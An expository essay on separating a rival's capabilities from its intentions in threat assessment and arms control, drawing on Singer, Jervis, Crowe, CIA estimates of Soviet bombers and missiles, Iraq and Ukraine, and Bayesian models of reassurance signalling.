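# Capabilities and Intentions in Threat Assessment and Arms Control

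## What the distinction means and why it matters

In November 2026 the American and Chinese presidents agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use artificial intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But neither government can see whether the other keeps to this. Threat assessment, the work of judging who could harm a state and who is likely to, has long faced the same difficulty. Analysts separate a rival's capabilities, which they can partly observe, from its intentions, which they have to infer and which may change before they have finished.

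A capability is a course of action that a state or a system can carry out, whether or not it ever does. An army that could reach a neighbour's capital in a week has that capability even in peacetime. An intention is what a state's leaders plan to do in given circumstances. The definition includes circumstances because most military plans are conditional. For example, a government may intend to fight only if it is attacked.

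A motive is the reason behind the plan, and it can be the opposite of what the plan suggests. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the example of France in 1799. Its government wanted only to keep what the Revolution had won, and concluded that it could do so only by attacking the coalition against it. Its motive was defensive, but it intended to attack, and its neighbours had to deal with that attack.

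### Singer's formula

A threat, in the analysts' sense, needs both a capability to do harm and an intention to do it. The American political scientist J. David Singer wrote this down as a formula in 1958, in a paper on disarmament. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces to that paper an adage that defence analysts still use:

Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent

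Singer multiplied capability by intent, so if either is zero, the threat is zero. If he had added them, a heavily armed friend would always look fairly dangerous.

When perceived threat is low, it matters which term is near zero. Suppose, purely for illustration, that capability and intent each run from 0 to 10. A state that scores 9 for capability and 0.1 for intent poses a perceived threat of 0.9. If observers then raise their estimate of its intent to 2, the product rises to 18, even though the state has built no new weapons. The same change for a state with a capability of 0.1 raises the product only from 0.01 to 0.2. The perceived threat from a powerful state that seems friendly could therefore rise sharply if observers changed their judgement about a few people's plans, whereas the threat from a weak state stays low whatever its leaders want.

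Greenhough illustrates the distinction with the end of the Cold War, arguing that the perceived Soviet threat fell to zero because the intent disappeared, not the weapons. The perceived threat probably didn't fall all the way to zero. Russia kept most of the arsenal, and Western governments have since come to see its intent as much more hostile.

The formula is a way of organising thought, and neither term has units. Both terms are estimates, and their product is a perception, which may be wrong. Greenhough notes that the formula resembles a standard expression for risk, the probability of an event times its impact, with intent roughly in place of probability and capability in place of impact. The comparison also reveals a weakness in the formula, which treats the two terms as separate even though observers constantly use one to estimate the other. For example, they see a neighbour buying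 tanks and conclude that it wants to use them.

### The case for relying on capabilities

Military capabilities such as warships, airfields and missile silos take years to build and need factories, crews and money, all of which leave traces that a rival can photograph, count or find in a budget. Intentions are in the minds of a few leaders, who can hide them, lie about them or change them overnight, and who may not have formed them yet. Jervis points out that even honest leaders cannot bind themselves or their successors to a peaceful course, because minds change, new people take office and new opportunities turn up.

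A state must build and deploy the means of attack before it can attack, whereas its intentions can change without warning. Jervis argues that when other states can recognise those means as offensive, they will nearly always have time to respond, because procurement is slow and hard to disguise.

This claim is only comparative, since capabilities can also be hard to assess. Governments conceal weapons, and sometimes exaggerate them to deter an attack. Training and morale do not show up in photographs. The argument is strongest for things that are large, slow to make and few in number.

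The problem became pressing for Britain after Germany decided in 1897 to build a battle fleet. In *Memorandum on the present state of British Relations with France and Germany*, the Foreign Office official Eyre Crowe (1907) gave the Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, two theories of what Germany wanted. Either it was deliberately seeking mastery of Europe and the seas, or it had no such plan and was only promoting its trade, culture and influence wherever it peacefully could. Crowe thought it was hard to tell with any certainty which theory was right, but he also thought Britain did not have to decide. The harmless policy could turn into the dangerous one at any stage, and a Germany that drifted into dominance would be as formidable as one that had planned it.

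German assurances did not help much. Crowe wrote that they might be insincere, or "honestly given but incapable of fulfilment". He had in mind the German Chancellor, who told parliament in 1904 that the new Anglo-French agreement did not endanger German interests in Morocco. About a year later, Germany was threatening France with war over those interests. The fleet was no help in deciding between the two theories, because on both of them Germany would be wise to build as strong a navy as it could afford. Crowe's answer was to leave Germany free to build, to lay down two British ships for every German one, and to resist as soon as British or allied interests suffered.

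The reasoning works only when both theories call for the same response. If concessions would calm an insecure Germany but encourage an aggressive one, somebody has to decide which Germany it is. Crowe had a view on this, and most of the memorandum is about German conduct, not German ships. He reviewed two decades of colonial quarrels and likened Germany's behaviour to that of a professional blackmailer, whose demands grow each time the victim pays. The commentary at Classics of Strategy treats that comparison as the memorandum's main contention. Crowe also did not think power was dangerous by itself. In the extract published as *Perceptions of German Foreign Policy in England*, he wrote that the danger from a predominant neighbour grows in proportion to both its power and its ambitions, which is close to Singer's formula of half a century later.

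Soldiers have a rule that a commander should plan for what the enemy can do rather than rely on a guess about what the enemy will do. Intelligence staffs therefore list the enemy's possible actions before they say which is most likely. This is sound advice in the field, where the commander already knows who the enemy is. A government in peacetime often doesn't know this, and the same rule can lead it to worst-case planning, which means preparing for the most harmful thing a rival could do regardless of how likely it is.

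### What capabilities leave out

Military capabilities, such as numbers of guns and aircraft, are not enough to distinguish an ally from an enemy. Jervis notes that after Hitler came to power, Britain and France each felt safer when the other bought more arms. The same weapons made both feel less safe when Germany had them.

A further problem arises when every state counts this way. Winston Churchill, as minister in charge of the British navy, worried that even small states were acquiring large warships that diplomacy, purchase or force might one day turn against Britain. A state that reasons like this needs to be able to beat all the others at once. One state might manage that with great effort, but they cannot all do so. In Jervis's view, states' security needs become compatible only when each expects some of the others to stay out of a war or to help, which is a judgement about intentions.

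Ignoring intentions therefore does more harm than unnecessary spending on arms. Jervis sees the main harm in lost cooperation and in avoidable arms races and wars. Judging an adversary's intentions too generously can be worse. British leaders of the 1930s, anxious not to provoke a needless conflict, believed Hitler had limited grievances. Yarhi-Milo suggests that the twentieth century might have gone very differently if they had understood what he wanted, and finds the same uncertainty about intentions in present-day relations between the United States and China, where each government distrusts the other's long-term aims.

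### The security dilemma

Jervis is the standard source on the security dilemma, in which steps that make one state safer make another less safe. This dilemma makes it dangerous to judge threats by capabilities. For example, a navy large enough to protect a country's food imports is also large enough to blockade another country. Private life has few parallels, because precautions such as barring the windows protect a household without threatening its neighbors.

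Grey told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct. The German navy was an instrument against Britain, but the British navy could seize German colonies and trade in any quarrel, whether or not Britain meant it for that purpose. Crowe partly recognized this. He conceded that a state supreme at sea would naturally inspire fear everywhere, but held that Britain could escape the consequences by pursuing aims that most other nations shared. He was asking foreigners to judge Britain by its intentions, although he thought it imprudent for Britain to judge Germany the same way.

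The dilemma gets worse when leaders do not realise they are in it. A government arms for defence and assumes that everyone can see this. When a neighbour objects or arms in reply, the government concludes that only an aggressor would react that way. In 1949 the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, made much the same argument to the Senate about the NATO treaty, citing a biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. The neighbour may be drawing the same conclusion about the first government.

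States can stay armed even if all of them would prefer to disarm. Jervis illustrates this with Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters share a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can ruin the hunt by chasing a rabbit. Similarly, each state most prefers that everyone disarm, then that it alone be armed, then that everyone be armed, and least prefers to be disarmed among armed neighbours. Jervis gives only this ranking, but the outcomes can be assigned invented values of 4, 3, 2 and 1. If *p* is the probability that the other side disarms, disarming is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so disarming is better only when *p* is above one half.

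If the other side could destroy a state that had disarmed, and that outcome scored −5 instead of 1, the threshold would rise to seven eighths. The rival would be no more hostile than before, but a mistake about it would do the state far more harm. Capabilities and intentions therefore cannot be assessed separately, because the greater a rival's capability, the surer a state has to be of its intentions before it can relax.

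Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two conditions. The first is whether territory is easier to take or to hold. When it is easier to hold, a state can offset a rival's build-up with a smaller one of its own, and the arms race tends to peter out. The second is whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can buy weapons that protect it without threatening anyone, its neighbours can recognise it as peaceful from its purchases, and a sudden order for offensive weapons serves as a warning. A ban on offensive weapons also becomes an obvious treaty to sign. A state's weapons would then be good evidence of its intentions, and much of the dilemma would go away.

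Diplomats between the world wars spent a great deal of time trying to draw a line between offensive and defensive weapons, without success. The Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga said that whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends on "which end of it you are looking at". France's foreign minister thought the only way to tell was to ask what the country concerned intended, but the point of sorting the weapons was to learn those intentions. Sir John Simon, for Britain, replied that some things were clearly on one side of the line even if it could not be drawn precisely.

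Jervis mostly agrees with Simon, but notes many exceptions. Fixed guns and fortifications cannot occupy a neighbour's land, and a state that relied mainly on them would threaten nobody. Yet Hitler built forts too, and his foreign minister expected them to keep France out while Germany dealt with central Europe. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which look purely defensive. Tanks led the German breakthrough of 1940 and would also have been the best means of stopping it. Peaceful states may also want offensive weapons, to retake lost ground or help an ally. So a force that can only defend is good evidence that a state does not intend to attack, at least for now, but having a force that can attack does not show that it does.

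### Limits on hardware and limits on conduct

In arms control, rivals agree to limit their weapons, or what they do with them, while remaining rivals. Verification means gathering evidence on compliance and judging whether it is sufficient. Inspection can do a lot to ease the security dilemma by settling present worries and giving warning of new dangers, but Jervis adds that even a perfect system could not rule out the other side later turning aggressive and arming itself accordingly.

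An agreement can address either side of the distinction by limiting hardware or limiting conduct. A limit on hardware restricts which physical items a party may have, how many, or of what size. An everyday example is a law that caps the engine size of a moped. An inspector can check the engine at any time while the moped is parked, without knowing anything about the rider. A limit on conduct restricts what a party or its systems may do, whatever they possess. Under a speed limit, for example, a driver may own a fast car but may not drive it at full speed, and somebody has to be watching when the offence happens.

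Limits on hardware reduce capability, so they still offer some protection if intentions become hostile, whereas limits on conduct leave capability unchanged and rely on the other party continuing to comply. Some limits on conduct are also much harder to check than others. A roadside camera can measure a car's speed but not the driver's attention, and a rule that a human must take part in a military decision is more like a rule about attention.

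## Estimating what a rival can do

Limits on hardware and the advice to judge rivals by their capabilities both assume that it is possible to find out what hardware a rival has. During the Cold War, American intelligence spent nearly all its effort on assessing the Soviet threat studying capabilities, as former CIA analyst Raymond Garthoff recounts in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. The CIA has since declassified many of its forecasts, so anyone can compare them with what the Soviet Union built.

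### Abbot Smith's procedure

Abbot Smith's *Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence*, from the mid-1950s, explains how to estimate what a rival can do. Smith was a senior member of the CIA board that drafted National Intelligence Estimates, the joint judgements that American intelligence agencies write for the president and his advisers.

Before anyone discusses a foreign country's capabilities, specialists count its army's divisions, economists study its factories and political scientists study its government. Smith reckoned that this takes nine tenths of the time. But a president cannot tell from a count of divisions what they could do to the United States, so the intelligence officer has to work out from the data which courses of action the country could take, such as landing troops on the Baltic coast.

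The officer then checks each course of action against the known facts to make sure the rival could really take it. He also checks the courses of action against one another, because a state may be able to do either of two things but not both, for example if both need the same ships. He then works out what each one would mean in practice for the rival and for the United States.

At this stage the list contains what Smith calls gross capabilities, which are what a state could do if it met no resistance. One such estimate was that China could send about 150,000 troops to Indochina and keep them supplied. A net capability is what a state could achieve against the opposition it would meet, as in the judgement that Israel's army of 49,000 could defeat any of its immediate neighbours. If American and Soviet strength grow in the same proportion, both sides' gross capabilities rise but their net capabilities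 do not change.

Policymakers mostly need the net figure, but the CIA often could not provide it. The armed forces held that intelligence officers should study the enemy and leave American war plans to commanders. As a result, Smith complained, no national estimate covered how a Soviet invasion of Western Europe would fare against the forces defending it.

A gross estimate of what a rival can do may leave out a major factor. In March 1956, US intelligence agencies forecast that by mid-1959 the Soviet Union could send about 815 bombers against the United States in a first strike, and that as many as 640 could reach their target areas. The forecast, which the CIA later reprinted in *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, allowed for operational problems along the way but deliberately ignored losses to American air defences.

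Harold Kehm, in *Notes on Some Aspects of Intelligence Estimates*, disliked both of Smith's terms, gross and net capability. He thought a truly gross capability had no limits, and so no practical meaning, because the Soviet Union could do almost anything without opposition. He also thought there was no single net capability. Moscow's ability to start a war in Thailand, for example, would depend on whether Burma and others supported the Thais, and on how soon. Kehm wanted analysts to state the conditions behind every capability they listed. This is good advice whichever terms they use, because a figure like 815 bombers misleads readers only if they don't know what was left out of it.

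Any large state could do far more than a readable document can list, so the last step is to shorten the list. Smith removes the capabilities that would hardly affect the United States and those that the state is unlikely to use. Removing the unlikely ones broke with the military rule of planning for what an enemy can do, which the US Army had taught its officers since the First World War. Kehm recalls an instructor who settled the argument for the rule by citing the German general von Kluck, who changed his mind four times in one day of that war and issued three different orders.

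Smith gives three grounds for calling a capability improbable. It may serve none of the state's objectives, it may go against the political, moral or psychological pressures on the state's rulers, or it may do them more harm than good. Britain, for instance, could have conquered Iceland and damaged American security, but this would have served no known British purpose.

Each of these grounds is a judgement about intentions, so a president who reads the finished list sees only the capabilities that officials in Washington thought a rival might want to use. Smith accepts this, and says that choosing what to leave out may be the most crucial step in the process. Few people expected Tito to turn against Stalin, or the United States to abandon isolationism, so he wants estimators to reject "many as improbable but none as impossible". Some improbable capabilities also stay on the list because their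 consequences would be so serious. Smith thought it very unlikely that Moscow would deliberately risk war with the United States, but every estimate on the Soviet Union included that war.

### The bomber gap

Smith's procedure starts from data, and in the 1950s American analysts had very little on the Soviet Union. The Soviet air force flew a new heavy bomber, the Bison, past foreign observers at the 1955 Aviation Day display. According to the CIA history, the air force seems to have sent the same ten aircraft round several times in different formations. The observers thought they had seen at least 20. Since no air force can get all its aircraft into the air at once, they inferred that up to 40 existed.

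In March 1956 the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had about 40 Bison and 35 Bear heavy bombers. They expected it to have 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. By Garthoff's figures, the Soviet Union never had more than 150 heavy bombers, plus about 50 that it used as tankers.

The estimators acknowledged that their evidence was incomplete, and that they had got from 75 aircraft to 700 partly by judging how Soviet leaders might see their own needs. They assumed that Moscow would think it essential to be able to attack American nuclear forces, would have to rely mainly on aircraft for some years, and so would put a lot of effort into building bombers. They combined these assumptions with an estimate of what Soviet factories could produce. The figure for 1959 was therefore largely a forecast of Soviet policy, although the document's title referred to "gross capabilities".

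American U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union in the summer of 1956. That July, they photographed nine long-range bomber bases, none of which had any Bisons. Photographs of aircraft factories, along with other technical intelligence, then let CIA analysts work out how many bombers the factories were making. Garthoff credits their findings with ending the scare by 1958.

The forecasts fell more slowly than the counts. John Eisenhower, the president's son and aide, compared two of the forecasts for the White House in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*. In the 1957 estimate, the agencies still expected 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers in 1960, but a year later they expected 100 to 200.

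American analysts underestimated the weapons that Moscow meant for Europe and Asia, so worst-case thinking doesn't explain all their errors. They expected the Soviet medium bomber force to level off at about 700, but by 1960 it was more than twice that size. They also estimated that the Soviets would need 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, but the force eventually reached 709. Garthoff explains that Americans cared most about weapons that could reach America and assumed that Soviet planners did too. Those planners were also worried about the American and allied forces near their borders.

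### The missile gap

Until early 1957 the agencies expected the first operational Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. That August the Soviet Union tested one successfully, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. By December the agencies were forecasting 100 ICBMs for mid-1959 and up to 500 for mid-1961.

Later forecasts were lower but still much too high. The table compares three of them with the number of operational launchers that analysts eventually established. The first two forecasts and the final counts come from *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a once-secret CIA study. The third forecast comes from *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), a national estimate that the State Department later published.

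| Date | Forecast of February 1960 | Forecast of June 1961 | Forecast of September 1961 | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 50–100 | 10–25 (in September) | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 100–200 | no figure | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 150–300 | 75–125 | 91 |

When the agencies issued the first of these forecasts, they had identified no ICBM launch sites outside the Soviet test range. They used the output of one missile factory as their low estimate and the output of two as their high estimate.

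In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. CIA analysts accepted this as fact, but he was bluffing. A year later Khrushchev said that he had about 3.6 million men under arms, when the latest American estimate was 4.3 million. This time he was telling the truth, and American intelligence agencies agreed with him after reexamining the evidence.

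Factory capacity limited how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, but how many Moscow would order depended on what it wanted them for. The agencies disagreed about that. Most thought Soviet leaders wanted enough to deter an attack, or to strike first if they saw one coming. The head of Air Force intelligence believed they wanted decisive superiority, and he forecast 640 launchers for mid-1963. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's missile analysis, told his director that the estimate of missile numbers was controversial mainly because the agencies could not agree on the Soviet goal.

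Money probably influenced the estimates too. In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird point out that the Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet missile threat, gave the highest numbers. The Army and Navy guessed lower and were closer to the truth, but they don't deserve much credit, because Bird and Bird find little evidence behind any of the figures.

By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range at Tyuratam. CIA analysts had learned from American contractors how much work it takes to deploy missiles on a large scale. According to Parkinson and Potter, Inlow concluded that a Soviet programme of the expected size would need up to 500,000 construction workers, but nobody could find any sign of them.

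An obvious explanation was that no such programme existed. But the U-2 had photographed only part of the country, and the estimators decided that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not mean a lack of deployment, according to a 1968 review in CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). Their logic was right, because showing that a country has no hidden missiles requires looking almost everywhere it could put them. But this was a reason to admit ignorance, and the agencies published numbers instead. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board of estimates, wrote in a draft briefing of February 1961 that he would have preferred to give none, but he felt that the threat was too serious for him to have the choice.

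On 1 May 1960 Gary Powers set out in a U-2 to photograph suspected missile complexes at Plesetsk and Yur'ya. His photographs might have settled the question, but Soviet air defences shot him down, and the flights over Soviet territory stopped. In August an American Corona satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. By September 1961 the agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half of the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be, and many of the suspected sites had proved empty. Interpreters also knew better what to look for, because deployed sites closely resembled the launch pads at the test ranges.

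The photographs showed few launchers, and other sources helped explain why. In October 1960 Moscow announced that the commander of its missile forces had died in an air crash. Analysts noticed an unusual number of flights into Tyuratam at the same time, and gradually worked out that a new type of missile had exploded there. The following spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax.

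The first Soviet ICBM was huge and ran on fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. In about 1958 Soviet leaders apparently decided to deploy only a few and wait for a better one. American analysts took the continued tests of the old missile as evidence that Moscow would deploy it widely.

The agencies used a different method for their September 1961 forecast for mid-1963, which was correct. For the low end, they assumed that the Soviet Union was building six launch complexes and would start two more by the end of the year. At eight launchers each, these complexes would hold 64, and the 10 or so launchers already in service brought the total to about 75. For the high end, they assumed 12 complexes, or 96 launchers, on top of an existing 25. They still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practical, but their figures now depended much more on construction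 work that satellites could photograph. They declined to forecast a total for any date after mid-1963.

### Iraq in 2002 and Russia in 2022

The Soviet missile programme existed, but American agencies have also misjudged whether a rival had a weapons programme at all. In October 2002 they judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The team that then searched the country found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme.

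The agencies had little recent evidence, because United Nations inspectors had left Iraq in 1998, but they knew a lot about Saddam Hussein. He had used chemical weapons against Iran and Iraqi Kurds in the 1980s, hidden weapons programmes from inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War, and endured years of sanctions that full cooperation might have ended. It was natural to conclude that he still had something to hide.

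Analysts then read ambiguous evidence in that light. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were parts for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Specialists at the US Department of Energy correctly thought the tubes were more likely to be for artillery rockets.

As in 1960, analysts inferred a capability from a presumed intention, and suspected concealment when they found no evidence. This reasoning also distorts Singer's formula, which multiplies capability by intention. An analyst who assumes that a state has weapons because it is hostile counts the hostility twice when applying the formula.

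The mistake about Iraq was harder to correct than the one about the missile gap. An ICBM complex takes a year or more to build and is visible from space. But a few hundred tonnes of chemical agent would fit in a warehouse, where satellites can't see it. Inspectors had to go inside to check, and they had less than four months between their return to Iraq in November 2002 and the invasion.

In early 2022 American officials estimated the size of the Russian forces around Ukraine reasonably well, at between 150,000 and 190,000 by mid-February. They also correctly judged that Russia intended to invade and warned of it publicly. But many of them expected Kyiv to fall within days. The Russian army failed to take the city and had withdrawn from the area around it by early April.

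The satellite photographs showed real troops and tanks, but they could not show how badly Russian commanders had planned the operation, how poorly they would supply it, or how many units were short of infantry. In Smith's terms, the analysts were about right on gross capability but badly wrong on net capability, partly because Ukrainian soldiers fought much harder than the American agencies had expected.

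Analysts had made a similar mistake about the Soviet army in the 1950s. According to Garthoff, their count of about 175 divisions was probably right. But they assumed that the divisions averaged 70 per cent of full strength, and a closer study in the early 1960s found that most had far fewer men and that the average was about half that level. The divisions that Western observers could watch most closely were in East Germany, and Moscow happened to keep those unusually well manned.

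### Which estimates to trust

Estimates of capability are most reliable for large objects that already exist, provided analysts have photographs of most of the places where they could be. Even the bomber and missile estimates became accurate once analysts had those photographs. Forecasts can be nearly as reliable over the time it takes to build such objects, which was about two years for Soviet launch sites. Longer forecasts depend on decisions that the rival may not have made yet, so estimating its forces five years ahead largely means predicting its intentions.

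Quality and skill are much harder to estimate, because a brigade looks the same from above whether or not its officers are competent. Software is probably the hardest to estimate, because an update can change what a drone can do without changing its appearance, and copying a program doesn't require a factory. This is also why people have to test an AI system to find out what it can do.

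## Judging what a rival intends

Long-range forecasts of a rival's forces depend on its intentions, so assessors must also judge those. They can use several kinds of indirect evidence: the size and type of the rival's forces, its military doctrine, its past behaviour, what its leaders say in public and in private, and any costly signals it sends.

Yarhi-Milo sorts a rival's long-term intentions into three types. An expansionist state is determined to extend its power beyond its borders. An opportunistic state also wants more power and may have plans to get it, but holds back when it expects to lose a lot by acting. A status quo state only wants to keep its relative position. An expansionist and an opportunist may do the same thing in a given year, so officials who agree on all the facts can still disagree about which type the rival is.

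### What the evidence can show

A change in a rival's forces is usually more informative than their size. For *Identifying intentions*, Rostoks (2017) interviewed ten senior Latvian officials about how they judged Russia. They regarded its military power as crucial, but Russia is always far stronger than Latvia, so they could not judge from its superiority alone when to worry. They also watched Russia's domestic politics and its record of breaking international agreements.

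Doctrine is the way armed forces expect to fight, and outsiders learn about it from manuals, exercises and stolen plans. It shows what a war would look like, but not whether one is coming. Warsaw Pact plans called for a fast advance into Western Europe, but the planners described it as a response to a NATO attack.

A rival's past behaviour and public statements can be better evidence of its intentions than people often assume. By mid-1934 Sir Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, had concluded that Hitler was determined to overturn the settlement in Eastern Europe, and soon. He relied on what Germany had already done and on what Hitler had written and said, and unlike most British ministers, he was right.

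Political scientists often dismiss public statements because anyone can make them. This is a good reason to discount peaceful statements, including promises never to use nuclear weapons first, since an aggressor would make them too. But a leader who announces hostile aims hurts his own position by alarming his neighbours and giving them time to arm, so other states have more reason to believe him.

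Scholars of China are having a similar argument. David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan (2026) read Chinese statements as evidence of stable intentions. A critic in *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026) replies that even if Beijing's goals have not changed, it has become more willing to take risks as its capabilities have grown. Both sides could be right. If an intention is a plan for given circumstances, a state that gains new weapons may well form new intentions even if its goals stay the same.

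A costly signal is an act that would hurt a hostile state more than a peaceful one. A state can send one by giving up something it cannot recover, as it might by withdrawing from an occupied country. It can also commit itself to a policy that would be damaging to abandon later, as it might by joining a treaty with strict inspections.

### How leaders and intelligence agencies judge

Yarhi-Milo studied which of this evidence officials use. She reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and interviewed former officials. Her three cases were British judgements of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American judgements of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and during Ronald Reagan's second term. She did not assess whether these judgements were correct, because she would first have had to establish what Hitler and the Soviet leaders intended.

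According to one of the three theses she compared, the capabilities thesis, observers infer a rival's intentions from changes in its military strength. According to another, the behaviour thesis, they rely on costly actions other than arming, such as invading a weaker country, withdrawing from one, or signing a binding agreement.

Her own selective attention thesis makes different predictions for leaders and intelligence agencies. It predicts that leaders notice evidence that fits their existing beliefs, as well as vivid evidence, especially from their own meetings with foreign leaders. Intelligence agencies use the evidence they know best, which is usually the rival's arsenal. To test each thesis, she checked whether judgements changed when the relevant evidence changed, and whether officials gave that evidence as their reason.

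Carter's advisers disagreed about Soviet intentions from early on. In February 1978 his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, sent him a table that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant. The table left out the Soviet military build-up, although including it would have supported Brzezinski's hawkish view. Brzezinski thought Soviet involvement in Ethiopia was part of a larger design, while Secretary of State Cyrus Vance saw it as an attempt to exploit an opportunity.

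Even the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 did not settle whether the Soviet Union was expansionist. Carter now decided that it was. He had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, six months earlier and thought they understood each other, so he took the invasion partly as a personal betrayal. Vance still thought Soviet motives were mainly defensive.

The intelligence agencies disagreed about Soviet intentions too, but they argued almost entirely from Soviet military strength. Agencies that thought Moscow was confident in its power expected it to behave more aggressively. Yarhi-Milo points out that this reasoning was circular, because the estimates of Soviet forces already rested on assumptions about Soviet intentions.

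The British case shows how badly both methods can fail. Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain met Hitler three times in September 1938. During the crisis he wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Hitler promised to leave the rest of Czechoslovakia alone if he got its German-speaking border areas, but his army occupied Prague the following March.

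The British Chiefs of Staff used the pace of German rearmament to estimate when Germany would go to war. In April 1938 they judged that Germany would not be ready before January 1942, but the war began in September 1939. The British military attaché in Berlin came much closer, reporting in November 1938 that Germany would probably fight the following autumn.

Yarhi-Milo finds the strongest support for selective attention. Her evidence about leaders is convincing, because they explained their reasons in letters, diaries and cabinet minutes. The Chiefs of Staff rarely discussed German intentions because the Foreign Office handled political questions, so her evidence about British intelligence is weaker. She acknowledges that the thesis cannot predict when a leader will change his mind, only that a hawk will be harder to reassure than a dove.

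Reagan relied on his personal impressions of Gorbachev as heavily as Chamberlain had relied on his of Hitler, and Reagan seems to have been right. The same method therefore led to one disastrous judgement and one very successful one. Because neither leader could tell at the time which kind he was making, these cases give little reason to trust personal impressions.

### The arithmetic of reassurance

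The political scientist Andrew Kydd has studied how a peaceful state can earn trust from a rival that has reason to doubt it. The peaceful state has to do something that a hostile state probably would not do. Yoder (2026) explains in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that what matters is how much a dishonest state would lose by copying the act, which need not hurt the peaceful state.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a rival is peaceful. The rival then withdraws its tanks from the border, which 80 per cent of peaceful states would do in its place but only 20 per cent of hostile ones. Out of 100 such rivals, 40 are peaceful and 32 of those withdraw. The other 60 are hostile and 12 of those withdraw. So 32 of the 44 states that withdraw are peaceful, or about 73 per cent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability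 in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

(0.4 × 0.8) ÷ (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) ≈ 0.73

Now suppose the rival only pledges to keep the peace, which 95 per cent of peaceful states and 90 per cent of hostile ones would do. The pledge barely raises the assessor's estimate of the chance that the rival is peaceful, from 40 per cent to about 41.

The table adds two less favourable cases and shows what the assessor should think if the signal never comes.

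| Signal | Peaceful states that send it | Hostile states that send it | Chance that the rival is peaceful if it sends the signal | Chance if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | 80% | 20% | 73% | 14% |
| Pledge | 95% | 90% | 41% | 25% |
| Withdrawal, when hostile states badly need to look peaceful | 80% | 60% | 47% | 25% |
| Withdrawal, when many peaceful states are afraid to make it | 40% | 20% | 57% | 33% |

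If the rival refuses to make the pledge, the estimate falls from 40 to 25 per cent. This may be one reason governments still ask for promises they would not rely on.

The last two rows illustrate problems that Yoder thinks earlier models of reassurance understated. A hostile state whose power is growing has good reason to behave well until it is stronger, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it will do later. A peaceful state may refuse to withdraw its tanks because that would leave it exposed if the other side were hostile. Yoder adds that the state receiving a signal often can't tell which issue the signal concerns. A state might give way on one border only because it cares more about another.

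Whether 73 per cent is enough depends on how harmful a mistake would be. In the earlier arms example, disarming made sense above a threshold of one half, or seven eighths if a mistake would be fatal. If peaceful states disarm and hostile ones do not, 73 per cent meets the lower threshold but not the higher one. A second signal of the same strength would raise the estimate to 91 per cent, which meets both. That figure holds only if the two signals are independent, but a hostile state willing to make sacrifices for one deception might well make them for another.

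The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. An assessor who initially puts the chance that the rival is peaceful at 5 per cent should raise it to only about 17 per cent after the withdrawal. Two officials with different starting estimates can therefore see the same act, reason correctly and still disagree about what to do.

### Gorbachev's reassurance

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in 1985. His early proposals required him to give up little, but in 1987 he accepted a treaty on intermediate-range missiles under which the Soviet Union had to destroy about twice as many missiles as the United States. In the spring of 1988, Soviet troops began to leave Afghanistan.

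On 7 December 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 men over two years, without asking for anything in return. He also promised to withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with units trained to force river crossings. A surprise attack on Western Europe would have needed those forces. By Kydd's logic, removing them was a strong signal, because a Soviet leader planning an attack would have lost much more by doing so than one who only wanted to defend his country.

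But it came too late to explain why Reagan changed his mind. He had already said in Moscow the previous May that his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" belonged to another era. Yarhi-Milo traces the change partly to costly acts, especially the withdrawal from Afghanistan and Gorbachev's proposals for competitive elections and an independent judiciary. Reagan also trusted his impressions from four summit meetings. He was particularly impressed when people on lists he had privately given Gorbachev began to get permission to leave the Soviet Union. Moscow gave up little by letting them go, but Reagan had asked for it himself.

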